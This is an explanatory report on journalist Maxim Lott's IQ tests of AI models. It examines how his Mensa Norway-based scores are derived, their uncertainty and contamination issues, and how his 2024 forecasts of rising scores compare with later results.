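# Maxim Lott's forecasts of rising AI IQ

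## How does Lott give an AI model an IQ score?

Maxim Lott is a journalist and television producer who gives IQ tests to AI models and publishes their scores. In March and September 2024, he extrapolated the rise in those scores to forecast when the best models would exceed IQ scores that few people reach. He based the forecasts on scores from his own adaptation of a free online puzzle test. He rewrote the test's pictures as words and extended its scale downward so that weak models would get a score too.

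Lott studied economics and mathematics, began as an intern at ABC News and by 2024 was an executive producer at Stossel TV, the online network of the libertarian presenter John Stossel, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Following the Numbers* (2024). In 2015 he and Stossel started Election Betting Odds, a site that converts betting-market prices into percentages. Lott later checked those percentages against results and found that three quarters of the candidates whom the markets put at 70 to 80 percent on the morning of an election won. He publishes his work on AI in a newsletter, Maximum Truth, which he says "uses data to answer important questions that the shallow media ignore" (quoted in Khan, *Maxim Lott*), and on a website, *Tracking AI*, which gives a range of chatbots political questionnaires and IQ questions every day and keeps their answers in a searchable database.

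An IQ score places a person among other people. Test makers first give their questions to a norm sample, a group that they choose to resemble the population the test is for, and then compare every later test-taker with that group, as RIOT IQ's *Why a Norm Sample Matters for IQ Test Accuracy* (2026) explains. Warne, in *IQ test for adults*, puts the average at 100 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. (Warne is chief scientist at the company behind RIOT IQ, which sells such a test, but this much is textbook.) In symbols, a person with a raw score of x gets

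IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

where m is the average raw score in the norm sample and s its standard deviation. About 16 percent of people fall below 85, and about 91 percent fall below 120. Without the sample there is no m and no s, and so no IQ, only a count of right answers.

### From pictures to words

Lott's public test is Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, a free quiz from the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society. It has 35 puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle shows a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and the test-taker picks which of six shapes, A to F, completes the pattern. The puzzles get progressively harder but all count the same, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. Mensa Norway reports scores only between 85 and 145 and warns that the quiz is no substitute for a professional test. Its page lists the population average as 100 but doesn't describe the norm sample behind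 that figure.

Lott first showed models the pictures from several tests of this kind, and every model failed. GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, answered 39 of 196 picture questions correctly, compared with an average of about 34 for random guessing. But Lott noticed in its explanations that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. He wanted to know how much of the failure was "bad thinking" and how much was "bad vision".

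Lott described all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in words, aiming for enough detail that a smart blind person could, in theory, draw them. In Mensa Norway's own practice example, every shape in the grid is black and each row repeats one shape. A verbal version would name the shape and colour in each of the eight filled boxes, then describe the six options. Putting a puzzle into words removes the need to see it, but may also reduce the reasoning required, because the writer decides which features to mention. A writer who already knows that the rule concerns shape is unlikely to leave shape out.

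In March 2024 Lott gave each model the verbalized test twice and averaged the results to reduce the role of luck. GPT-4 averaged 13 right out of 35, which Mensa Norway scores as an IQ of 85. Anthropic's Claude 3, which came out while Lott was writing up the results, scored above 100 by the same method. Lott's hunch about vision was at least partly right, since GPT-4 got a score only when the puzzles were put into words, but it still missed an average of 22 puzzles in that form.

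Later work on models that read images also suggests that "bad vision" is the first obstacle. *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (Cohen, 2024) describes a trial of 24 such models on picture puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, the classic test of this type. The open-source models did very badly. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark that tests perception and reasoning separately, provides strong support by tracing about 56 percent of failures to perception alone, 43 percent to perception and reasoning together, and 1 percent to reasoning alone. The failures that involved both also help explain why a perfect description would not correct every answer.

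### The scale below 85

Most models in March 2024 did worse than GPT-4, and Mensa Norway's test gives no score under 85. Lott noticed that each question near the bottom of the range was worth 3 points, so he estimated scores below 85 by continuing to subtract 3 points per question. He conceded that this was not the standard method.

The extension fixes what a model gets for knowing nothing. With six options a random guesser expects 35/6, or about 5.83, right answers. That is 7.17 fewer than the 13 that earn an 85, and so

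85 − 3 × (13 − 5.83) = 85 − 21.5 = 63.5

which is the baseline that Lott published. A model earns it by realising that it should pick a letter. This makes low scores on his lists easy to misread. Fewer than one person in a hundred scores below 63.5, so a model at 70 sounds like a person with a severe disability; in fact it has got about two more puzzles right than a die would.

The 3-point rule still roughly holds at higher scores. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly in September 2024 and scored 120. Going from 13 correct answers to 25 therefore raised the score from 85 to 120, or about 2.9 points per answer.

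### How much of a score is luck?

Lott checked his results against chance by simulating a million random guessers on 70 questions, the total from both runs, and published the share of them that each model beat. GPT-4 got 26 of the 70 right, far more than guessing would produce, since a guesser averages 11.7 with a standard deviation of 3.1. But a model that clearly beats chance can still have a quite uncertain IQ score, and Lott gave no margin of error for the scores.

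The following rough estimate of the margin of error is this report's, not Lott's. Suppose a model has the same probability p of solving each puzzle, and its answers are independent. The number it gets right out of 35 then has a standard deviation of √(35 × p × (1 − p)). For GPT-4, with p = 13/35, this is 2.86 questions. Averaging two independent runs divides it by √2, giving 2.02 questions, or about 6 IQ points. The usual 95 percent interval around GPT-4's score of 85 therefore runs from about 73 to 97. Two models that each took the test twice would need to score about 17 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap.

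Because the puzzles get harder, a model will nearly always solve the first few and nearly always miss the last few, so its score should vary less from run to run than the formula implies. But both runs use the same 35 puzzles, so a second run adds no information if the model gives identical answers. The error from Mensa Norway's particular choice of puzzles also stays at 2.86 questions, or nearly 9 points, however many runs are done, and reducing it would require more puzzles.

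### The offline test

Another drawback of Mensa Norway's puzzles is that they are public, so companies that collect text and images from the internet to train models can find them. If test questions or answers are in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Psychologists call the human version the practice effect, and testing manuals therefore warn examiners to treat a quick retest with caution. Lott's verbal descriptions gave some protection at first, since no model could have memorised wording he had only just written, but a model might still have been trained on the original puzzles and discussion of their answers.

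By September 2024 Lott had added a second set of puzzles and kept it off the public internet. What's brewing in AI's *o1 has an IQ of ≈120* (2024) reported that every model scored lower on this offline test, but o1 kept a large lead. That lead is good evidence that o1 had not come first simply by memorising answers. The lower scores are harder to interpret, because they could result from contamination on the public test, or from an offline test that is somewhat harder or converts right answers into slightly fewer IQ points. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to give both tests to the same people and set the two scales so that those people score alike on each. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* (April 2025) lists score conversion among the things Tracking AI had not made transparent. Until Lott documents the conversion, an offline score is better evidence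 than a public one that a model solved fresh puzzles, but a less reliable measure of where the model falls on the human scale.

The questions are also "offline" only in a limited sense, because Lott has to send them through a company's servers to test its commercial model. According to CryptoSlate, Tracking AI acknowledges that its precautions cannot rule out indirect exposure to the questions or simple familiarity with this type of puzzle.

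Tracking AI first averaged two runs, but by April 2025 it reported each score, on both tests, as the average of a model's seven latest runs, without error bars. If runs are independent, as assumed above, averaging seven would reduce the standard error for a model like GPT-4 from 6 points to about 3, though the score would still depend on which puzzles the test happens to include. The CryptoSlate article's figure of 100 questions for the offline test may be unreliable, because the article also says that models choose among four answers from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". That scale fits the site's political quiz but can't be used to answer a puzzle with six options.

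Tracking AI also lists separate entries for versions of a model that process the test images directly. OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 on the public test when given descriptions and 86 when given images; on the offline test it scored 107 and 97. CryptoSlate suggested that training on images might make a model reason less efficiently. A simpler explanation is that the two entries faced different tasks, since Lott had already put the images into words for one of them. The gap has since narrowed. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026) puts the image-reading version of GPT-5.4 Pro at 145, close to the 150 in CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. That 150 is above the highest score Mensa Norway gives, so someone has extended the scale at the top as well.

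### Do human norms apply to a machine?

The main objection would remain even with better puzzles and more runs. In *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* (2023), Chris Chapman, a former clinical psychologist, argues that a human IQ scale has no meaning for a language model. Test makers observe differences among people, form a theory of those differences, write questions to capture them, check that the questions work on people and then set the scale using people's scores. No step involves a machine. Vocabulary may be a fair sign of intelligence in humans because they learn words slowly and forget them, but a dictionary contains many words without being intelligent.

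The argument is strongest when a narrow test is used to measure something broad. A person's score on thirty-five pattern puzzles is evidence of their general ability only because human abilities are correlated. Clearer Thinking's *Beyond simple intelligence tests* found that performance on nearly every cognitive task it tried correlated positively with performance on nearly every other, and that a single factor accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Someone who does well on the puzzles will probably also learn a new job quickly. A machine's abilities need not be correlated in this way. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests but could only answer a few standard types of IQ question.

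Language models are far more general than that program, and their abilities do seem to correlate to some degree. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that models which do better on one kind of test tend to do better on others. This answers part of Chapman's objection, because if abilities rise together across models, a puzzle score can help to rank them. But to place a model on the human scale, it would also need something like a human balance of abilities. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted parts of the Wechsler adult intelligence test, had clinical psychologists score models against human norms, and found a very uneven profile. When a model's abilities are that uneven, its IQ depends heavily on which ones the tester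 picks.

An AI model's score also depends on the format of the questions. In August 2025, Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues published results for 18 models in *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*. They used a self-scoring IQ suite from 1996, with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual questions, and set the models to give their most likely answer each time to keep randomness low. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the top models scored about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 got 79 percent of verbal questions right and 53 percent of numerical ones. Every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in an overlapping figure. Hidden instructions also affected scores. Microsoft's Bing Chat ran in three modes on the same underlying model, and the "creative" mode scored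 highest, at up to 132. Several of these models are old by now, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the form of the question produced a 22-point difference between text and visual scores, which is about as large as the difference between an average person and one in the top tenth.

Abdelkarim and colleagues nevertheless defend IQ tests as a fixed measure for comparing models over time, and Lott makes a similar case. He wrote in March 2024 that his ranking helped him see which AIs would be most productive to try, and think about AI capability and existential risk. When o1 took the lead that September, he called it a breakthrough "if IQ tests say anything". He wants the scores to show relative progress. For that, the test has to stay the same and better models have to score higher on it, but a model that scores 120 does not have to resemble a person who scores 120.

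## What did Lott predict, and how did he reach his dates?

Lott made his first forecast in March 2024, in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024). He had given the first three generations of Anthropic's Claude the same verbalized questions, and the scores rose in nearly even steps. Claude 1, from March 2023, scored 64, Claude 2, from July 2023, scored 82, and the new Claude 3 scored 101. According to a summary of the post in Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), he suggested that a model would answer every question correctly in about 4 to 10 years if AI kept up that pace.

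Lott reportedly predicted that the next Claude would come out in 12 to 16 months and score about 120, that a later one would score about 140, and that a model after that would answer every question correctly. He predicted a score of about 106 for the next ChatGPT. Secondhand reports disagree about when he expected a score of 140, but his other numbers allow a fairly good estimate of the date.

### Six more answers per version

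The forecast is easier to follow in right answers than in IQ points. At roughly three points a question, 64 means 6 right, 82 means 12 and 101 means about 18.5. Claude therefore gained 12.5 answers in two steps, or 6.25 per version. Three more steps of that size look like this:

- 18.5 + 6.25 = 24.75 right, an IQ of about 120
- 24.75 + 6.25 = 31 right, an IQ of about 140
- 31 + 6.25 = 37.25 right, which is more than the 35 questions on the test

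Lott seems to have calculated the figure for ChatGPT the same way, but with less data. GPT-4 scored 85, which is 21.5 points above the 63.5 expected from random guessing. Another gain of that size would put the next model at 106.5.

Lott's dates seem to come from extending the gaps between Claude releases. Claude 2 came four months after Claude 1, and Claude 3 came eight months after Claude 2. If each gap is four months longer than the last, the next three are 12, 16 and 20 months. If each gap is double the last, they are 16, 32 and 64 months. The next Claude would therefore arrive in 12 to 16 months, which is exactly the range Lott reportedly gave. The three gaps add up to 48 months (4 years) with the first method and 112 months (a little over 9 years) with the second, close to his "4 to 10 years". This is a reconstruction, but both ranges are unlikely to fit this well by accident.

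Counting the 16 to 32 months from the release of the 120-point model puts the 140-point Claude 28 to 48 months after March 2024, between July 2026 and March 2028. Someone who counted them from March 2024 instead would get July 2025 to November 2026, which may explain why the reports disagree.

### Counting versions or counting months

The same three scores give a much earlier date if one fits them against calendar time instead of version number. Claude's score rose 37 points in a year, from 64 to 101. At that rate, the remaining 39 points to 140 would take less than 13 months, so a model would reach 140 in about March 2025, 16 months before the earliest date on the reconstructed schedule.

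All of this difference comes from the assumption that the gaps between versions would lengthen. Let n be the number of versions after Claude 1 and t the months since March 2023. The score is about 64 + 18.5n, and the two ways of continuing the gaps give

t = 2n(n + 1), if each gap is four months longer than the last

t = 4(2ⁿ − 1), if each gap is double the last

If the gaps between versions lengthen steadily, the score grows roughly with the square root of time. Doubling gaps make it grow very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of time, because each new version takes about as long to arrive as all the earlier ones combined. Both formulas give 4 months for Claude 2 and 12 months for Claude 3, so they fit the past equally well. The straight line fits slightly less well, giving Claude 2 a score of 76 instead of 82, but chance alone could easily move a two-run score by 6 points.

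The table extends each trend from Claude 3's score of 101. Its last column uses 151 as the score for full marks, following the conversion in *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 网易. The bottom row shows a different series, explained below.

| Method | 120 | 140 | All 35 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude by date, 37 points a year | September 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
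| Claude by version, each gap four months longer | March 2025 | July 2026 | March 2028 |
| Claude by version, each gap doubling | July 2025 | March 2028 | July 2033 |
| Best model from any company by date, 16 points a year | May 2025 | August 2026 | April 2027 |

The date for a perfect score moves by eight years depending on how one treats two gaps between releases. Lott's assumption was reasonable, because each generation of models had needed more computing power than the last, which takes time and money to assemble. But a release date also depends on what a company's competitors are doing and what it decides to call a new version. By September 2024, *What's brewing in AI* was already describing a "Claude 3.5" as the runner-up on Lott's test, and it is not obvious whether that counts as a full generation, half of one or none.

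### How much can three scores support?

Claude's two gains, 18 points and then 19, are so similar that they make the trend look more solid than it is. The difference between them has a standard error of about 14 points, by the same rough formula that gave GPT-4's score a standard error of 6. If Lott had run the tests again, he might well have seen a gain of 12 points followed by one of 25, and drawn a curve that bent upward.

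Claude 1 is a bigger problem. Its 6 right answers are what a random guesser gets, so its score may not measure ability at all. One can try to correct for this. Suppose a model really solves k puzzles and guesses the rest. The number it gets right, r, should then be about

r = k + (35 − k)/6, so k = (6r − 35)/5

Correcting for guessing gives 0.2 puzzles solved for Claude 1, 7.4 for Claude 2 and 15.2 for Claude 3. The gains are still roughly even, at about 7.5 puzzles per version, and Claude would still need three more versions to finish the test. Guessing therefore has little effect on the arithmetic.

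No formula can recover how far Claude 1 was from solving its first puzzle, because a much weaker program would also have solved none and scored about 64. If Claude 1 was close to solving one, the step to Claude 2 was about as big as the step to Claude 3, as Lott assumed. If it was far from solving any, the step to Claude 2 was much bigger, and progress per version was already slowing. Leaving Claude 1 out doesn't help, because the two remaining scores fit steady, slowing or accelerating progress equally well.

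The series also covers only one company, Anthropic, which started behind OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as Claude 1, and Lott scored it at 85. The frontier score, the highest of any model available at the time, rose from 85 to 101 over the year, a gain of 16 points and less than half of Claude's 37. (Lott tested GPT-4 a year after its release, and OpenAI may have improved it in the meantime, so the true rise may have been somewhat larger.) Much of Claude's gain came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, and that part could not be repeated.

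This makes Lott's caution look better. A straight-line extension of the frontier score reaches 140 in August 2026, within a month of the early end of his reconstructed range. He used a series that rose faster than the field as a whole, but he also made an assumption that slowed its projected rise, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### o1 and the September 2024 forecast

The scores hardly moved for the next six months. Then OpenAI released o1, and on 14 September 2024 Lott wrote on X that it "blows other AIs out of the water". He said he was surprised because there had been no public progress for half a year. The *What's brewing in AI* writer tried the hardest puzzle that o1 had solved and failed it.

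Lott's tone had changed since earlier in the year, when he held that AI still lacked the general intelligence of humans, according to 网易. In February 2024, Google's Gemini Advanced had answered the easiest question on the test by inventing equations of the form A + B = C, although the puzzle contains no arithmetic. Unlike Gemini Advanced, o1 tried out steps and checked them before answering.

With 25 right answers and a score of 120, o1 was 6.5 answers ahead of Claude 3. That is almost exactly one step of the March forecast, but it took 6 months instead of 12 to 16, and the model came from a different company. The forecast for the next Claude could only give a latest date for the whole field, since another company might get there first. The straight line by calendar date did put a model at 120 in September 2024. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the same line had scores rising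 by 3 points a month all summer, when they actually stayed flat. The jump came from a new way of using models, and Lott could not have predicted its timing from three Claude scores.

Lott then made his second forecast: "We should start seeing AIs breaking 140 IQ in 2026." He names neither a test nor a method in that sentence, which The Deep Dive quotes. The same article puts estimates of o1's IQ between 100 and 120. The upper figure is o1's score on the public test, and the lower one presumably reflects the offline test, on which every model did worse.

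To reach 140 during 2026, a model starting from 120 would have to gain 9 to 15 points a year, and one starting from 100 would have to gain 17 to 31. The frontier score had risen from 85 to 120 in the 18 months since GPT-4's release, or about 23 points a year. At that rate, a model starting from 120 would reach 140 in the summer of 2025, and one starting from 100 would reach it in about June 2026. So if Lott extended the recent trend, his date makes more sense for the offline test.

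He could instead have left the date where it was, because the shorter gaps in his March schedule already put 140 in July 2026. He could also have moved the schedule forward and counted 16 months from o1, which gives January 2026. All of these methods give the same year, so we can't tell from the year which one he used. The choice of test matters, however. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 150 on the public test in 2026, as CryptoSlate reported, while the best offline score that July was 136, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

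### Lott's charts

Tracking AI's IQ rankings open with a bell curve of human IQ scores, with an icon marking each model's score. The chart has no dates, so readers can only see a trend by comparing it with older versions. According to 网易, the icons were once scattered across the low end, but by September 2026 they had bunched up so tightly at the far right that they overlapped.

A bell curve also changes how big each gain looks. A model that goes from an IQ of 101 to 120 overtakes about 38 percent of people. One that goes from 120 to 140 overtakes fewer than 9 percent, although each gain takes about six more correct answers. Someone who looks only at the share of people overtaken may think that progress is slowing when the number of correct answers is rising as fast as before.

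Another of Lott's charts counts how many models solved each question. In September 2026, nearly all of the more than 30 models he tests each week solved the first ten questions, but only five solved question 35 and only two solved question 33. Six more correct answers are clearly harder to get near the top of the test than near the bottom. Lott treated them as equal in his March arithmetic, but the rising difficulty was a reason to expect smaller steps near the end, apart from any delay between releases.

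ETtoday's July 2026 report gives new scores but no new date from Lott. The closest thing to a prediction on the bell curve is the label beside the line at 151, which describes that score as the highest possible on the test "for now". This wording sounds more like a plan to change the test than a view about the models.

### Abundance, extinction and takeover

Lott attached more significance to the top of the test than to other records. In March 2024 he thought that continued growth could lead to a "post-scarcity" society, where machines produce so much that people no longer go short of material goods. He also acknowledged that AI might wipe out humanity. His forecast can't show which outcome is more likely, because puzzle scores measure what models can do, and the outcome depends just as much on the models' goals and who controls them.

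Lott gave a rough threshold for when AI "taking over the world" would become a realistic concern. In Best of AI's paraphrase, models would first have to answer every question correctly without special accommodations. The accommodations are evidently his verbal descriptions of the pictures, because the same summary notes that the models still lagged in vision. On the March schedule, the concern would become realistic in 2028 at the earliest, and later if models were slow to learn to read the pictures.

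Models got there sooner than Lott predicted. NetEase (网易) reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had answered all 35 questions correctly in seven consecutive runs, working from the pictures. That result meets Lott's threshold for treating AI takeover as a realistic concern. Contamination may have raised the scores, but it is hard to argue that a model with this record still needs special help.

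The threshold makes some sense, because people can probably outmanoeuvre a machine they can easily outthink, and a perfect score removes the last visible human advantage on the test. But a model could be dangerous well before that point, since a program can break into computer systems without being good at shape puzzles. A perfect score also doesn't show that a model can carry out a long plan, or that it has any wish to. Lott seems to have seen that this last question needed its own test, as his plans for Tracking AI include an alignment quiz for each model, "to see how it's feeling about humanity".

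## Have later models followed the projected trend?

On the public Mensa Norway test, the best models reached Lott's projected scores sooner than he expected. On the offline test they have stayed close to his schedule. The highest offline score reported so far is 136, from July 2026, and his forecast for that year was 140.

Tracking AI's rankings show only each model's current average, so the history of the top score has to be pieced together from reports that recorded the rankings on different dates. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) gives rounded figures for both tests in September 2025. *IQ of AI* (Dogra, 2025) lists the public scores of 16 models in December 2025. Diakov, a writer for the news site Aigazine, describes the offline record in March 2026. A dash in the table means the report covers only the other test.

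| Date | Best public score | Best offline score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 101 (Claude 3) | 92 | *AIs ranked by IQ*; Diakov |
| September 2024 | 120 (o1) | about 100 (o1) | The Deep Dive |
| April 2025 | 136 (o3) | 116 (o3) | CryptoSlate |
| September 2025 | about 140 | about 125 | Jaš |
| December 2025 | 147 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | – | Dogra |
| March–April 2026 | 150 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | about 130 | CryptoSlate; Diakov |
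| July 2026 | – | 136 (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) | ETtoday |
| September 2026 | 151 (GPT-6 Astra) | – | 网易 |

The score of 92 is the least certain entry because Diakov dates it only to "two years ago", before Lott had written the offline test. Lott presumably tested that model later.

### The next Claude and the next ChatGPT

Lott's forecast for Claude looks very good. He reportedly expected the next version between March and July 2025, with a score of about 120, and Claude 4 came out in May 2025. Both Claude 4 models, Opus and Sonnet, scored 118 in a 13 June list on Mr Branding's blog page *From OpenAI's o3 to Grok-3 Vision* (2025). However, Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) listed Sonnet at 127 on 5 June, and Electronics360 (2025) gave the same figure on 1 July. Luck alone is unlikely to move a seven-run average down nine points in eight days and then back up, so the lists may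 describe different settings of the model. On either score, Claude 4 was within three correct answers of the forecast.

The date is right only if Claude 4 counts as the next Claude. According to the research group Epoch AI's model list, Anthropic had already released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, little more than three months after Claude 3. Lott had been counting in whole numbers, so it's natural to skip Claude 3.5, but that reading is easier to settle on in hindsight.

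Lott's forecast of 106 for the next ChatGPT was a decent guess if it is applied to GPT-4o, the next model OpenAI released, in May 2024. GPT-4o scored 95 in April 2025, as CryptoSlate reported, and 109 in Dogra's December list. If he meant GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, his forecast was far too low. The top public score was about 140 a month after that release, and by December even the standard version of GPT-5.2 scored 126. His Claude forecast, by contrast, works only if one ignores the intermediate release.

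Even the successful Claude forecast was a poor guide to the best available model's score. Eight months before Claude 4 appeared, o1 had scored 120, and one month before, o3 had scored 136.

Lott's schedule next called for a Claude model scoring about 140, between July 2026 and March 2028 by the reconstructed dates. Claude's scores on the public test hardly moved at first. Opus 4.5 scored 124 in December 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 123, no better than the higher figure for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 5 Fable scored 130 on the offline test in July 2026, according to ETtoday. Leading models have usually scored 10 to 20 points higher on the public test, so Claude 5 Fable probably reached 140 there, at the start of the projected period.

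Lott was clearly too cautious about a perfect score, which took two and a half years instead of 4 to 10.

### Has a model broken 140?

Lott's second forecast, made 15 months before 2026 began, was that AIs would start breaking 140 that year. On the public test, this happened early. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro had both reached 141 by 20 December 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 147. Jaš's rounded figure suggests that the first model reached 140 around September, so Lott was off by between a few days and a few months.

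Reports of the offline record seem to conflict. In March 2026 Diakov described a model that had reached "Mensa-level", the top 2 percent of people, for the first time. But 凤凰网科技's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 was the first to score above 130, after a year in which every flagship model had scored just below it.

Both can be right. A score of exactly 130 beats 97.7 percent of people, which rounds to 98, so a model could reach the top 2 percent in March without exceeding 130. The claim of being stuck for a year is exaggerated, though, since o3 scored only 116 in April 2025. IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* reports that Grok-4 scored 126 in late November, narrowly behind Gemini 3 Pro. The article doesn't name the test, but Diakov gives Grok-4's scores as 126 offline and 136 public, so 126 must be the offline score. The record most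 likely rose slowly from the mid-120s to 130 over the winter and stayed there until GPT-5.6.

Other forecasters had expected roughly this. *When will the first AI model exceed 130 IQ* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, concerned tests outside a model's training data. The combined estimate of the ten people who answered was 2 April 2026, about three and a half months before the reports on GPT-5.6.

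No model had scored above 140 offline by July 2026. But the best score was 4 points short and predates GPT-6 Astra, so a model may well have passed 140 since.

### The top of the public test

Mensa Norway gives no score above 145, yet Tracking AI has published scores of 147, 150 and 151. The most likely explanation is that Lott also extended his rule of 3 points per answer upward. GPT-4 scored 85 with 13 right answers. The other 22 answers would add 66 points, so full marks would give 151, the top score on Tracking AI's chart. The official maximum of 145 corresponds to 33 right answers, and the last two add 6 points. A line through GPT-4's and o1's results would put full marks at about 149, which can't be right if GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150.

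Under this rule, a score of 150 must be an average, because 34 right answers in a single run give 148 and 35 give 151. If Tracking AI still averages seven runs, a model that scores 150 made two or three mistakes in 245 answers. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 Pro made nine or ten mistakes and o3 made about 35, or five per run.

Scores this high are hard to interpret as human IQs. About one person in 740 scores above 145, and about one in 3,000 above 151. A norm sample would have to include many thousands of people to show where those levels fall, and the last 6 points come from arithmetic alone. The time limit also gives people only 43 seconds per puzzle, so some who would solve all 35 in an afternoon must run out of time. CryptoSlate pointed out that models receive the whole prompt at once and have no comparable limit on speed.

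The ceiling also narrows the gaps between the strongest models. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) listed Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the image-reading version of GPT-5.4 Pro at 145 in April, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 141. It called the first two joint leaders, apparently leaving out the text version of GPT-5.4 Pro. A month later, VentureBeat (2026) quoted the publisher Visual Capitalist describing the top of the ranking as "compressed". Companies may really have been converging, but models that can solve nearly every puzzle will score within a few points of each other anyway. Scores further below the ceiling could still differ widely, and a Mistral model scored 97.

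The pace of progress looks different when measured by mistakes. o1 missed 10 questions and o3 missed about 5, so mistakes halved in seven months while the score rose 16 points. Between December 2025 and April 2026, mistakes fell by roughly three quarters, from nine or ten in seven runs to two or three, but the score rose only 3 points. The counts are too small to prove that progress sped up, but they show that it would have looked like a slowdown on the IQ scale either way.

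### Words and pictures

Many later models have taken the public test both from Lott's descriptions and from the pictures themselves:

| Model | Date | Score from words | Score from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 Pro | April 2025 | 122 | 86 |
| o3 | June 2025 | 133 | 86 |
| Claude 4 Opus | June 2025 | 118 | 80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | June 2025 | 118 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 141 | 111 |
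| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 141 | 123 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 147 | 135 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | April 2026 | 150 | 145 |

In Mr Branding's figures from June, o3 scored 47 points lower on pictures than on text. This contradicts what CryptoSlate wrote when o3 came out, that the model interpreted images so well that it broke the pattern of lower scores on pictures. The gap closed over the following year. On the offline test, the image-reading versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136, the same as the text versions.

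The picture scores are the fairer comparison with people, who also have to see the puzzle to solve it. They rose much faster than the others, from 97 for the better Claude 4 model to 135 for GPT-5.2 Pro six months later, in late December 2025. Lott's second forecast also did best on these scores. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 in April 2026, so models that read the pictures almost certainly passed 140 in 2026, as he had predicted. Lott can't take full credit, because he based the forecast on a model that had the puzzles described to it.

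### Why are offline scores lower?

In April 2025, o3 scored 20 points lower on the offline test than on the public one, and Grok-4 later scored 10 points lower offline. The gaps could come from chance, harder offline puzzles or contamination.

Chance can't explain much of why text models score lower offline. A seven-run average has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4. A single model could score 9 or 10 points lower through bad luck, but the offline scores have been consistently lower across text models.

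Sources disagree on whether the offline puzzles are harder. SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* says the offline test was designed to match the Mensa test in difficulty, whereas CryptoSlate calls it harder. Greater difficulty alone should lower similar models' scores by similar amounts, but in April 2025 the drops differed widely. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, scored 9 points lower offline than on the public test (97 versus 106), while GPT-4o scored 31 points lower (64 versus 95). A score of 64 is about what random guessing would get on Lott's public scale.

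Contamination could produce such an uneven pattern, because companies train their models on different data. Lott may have contributed to the contamination, since his March 2024 post included detailed examples of his verbal descriptions of the puzzles. The training data for later models could have included some of his wording as well as the original puzzles.

Jaš suspects contamination for a different reason. He noticed that in September 2025 older models still did fairly well on the public test, while nearly all the leaders on the offline test were new. He suggested that the older models had trained on material about Mensa's questions. This is weak evidence, because newer models have usually trained on more recent data, which should contain at least as much discussion of the puzzles, so contamination should help them too.

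One exception is the image-reading version of o1 Pro, which scored 97 on the offline test and 86 on the public one. If it had memorised Mensa's pictures, it should have done better on the public test. Models may mostly remember text, or Lott's own puzzles may be easier to make out as images. With so few questions, the 11-point difference could also come from which puzzles each test happens to include.

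The offline test is probably somewhat harder for all models, and contamination probably adds to the gap for some. The evidence for contamination is strongest for GPT-4o and much weaker for Llama 4 Maverick, whose 9-point loss can be explained without it.

### Line, jumps or plateau?

A straight line fits the public record quite well through the end of 2025. The top score rose from 85 in March 2023 to 147 in December 2025, or about 22 points a year, and every record in the table from that period is within 7 points of a line between those two scores. The line reaches 151 in February 2026. After that, the scores flatten because they have reached the test's maximum.

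The rise came in jumps. Scores were flat in the summer of 2024, then o1 added 19 points and o3 another 16. A forecaster extending a straight line could have predicted the level a year or two ahead, but not the month of the next gain.

Scores from different years are comparable only if the test and scoring stayed the same. Llama 4 Maverick offers a rough check of this because Meta published the model's weights, and nobody can change the copies people have downloaded. It scored 106 in April 2025 and 107 in December 2025. GPT-4o gained 14 points over the same months, but OpenAI can update that model without renaming it.

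A straight line can still go badly wrong if it starts in the wrong place. Jaš fitted lines to Tracking AI's scores in September 2025 and projected 170 on the public test a year later. On Lott's scale, that would take 41 right answers out of 35. The slope was also too steep. Jaš included only models released from May 2024 onward, which left out Claude 3, and so his public series starts at about 80 when the real record was already 101. Starting from 80 gives a rise of 45 points a year; starting from Claude 3 gives 26. (The paper needs some caution in general. One of its references has the identifier "neurips2025-12345", which looks like a placeholder.)

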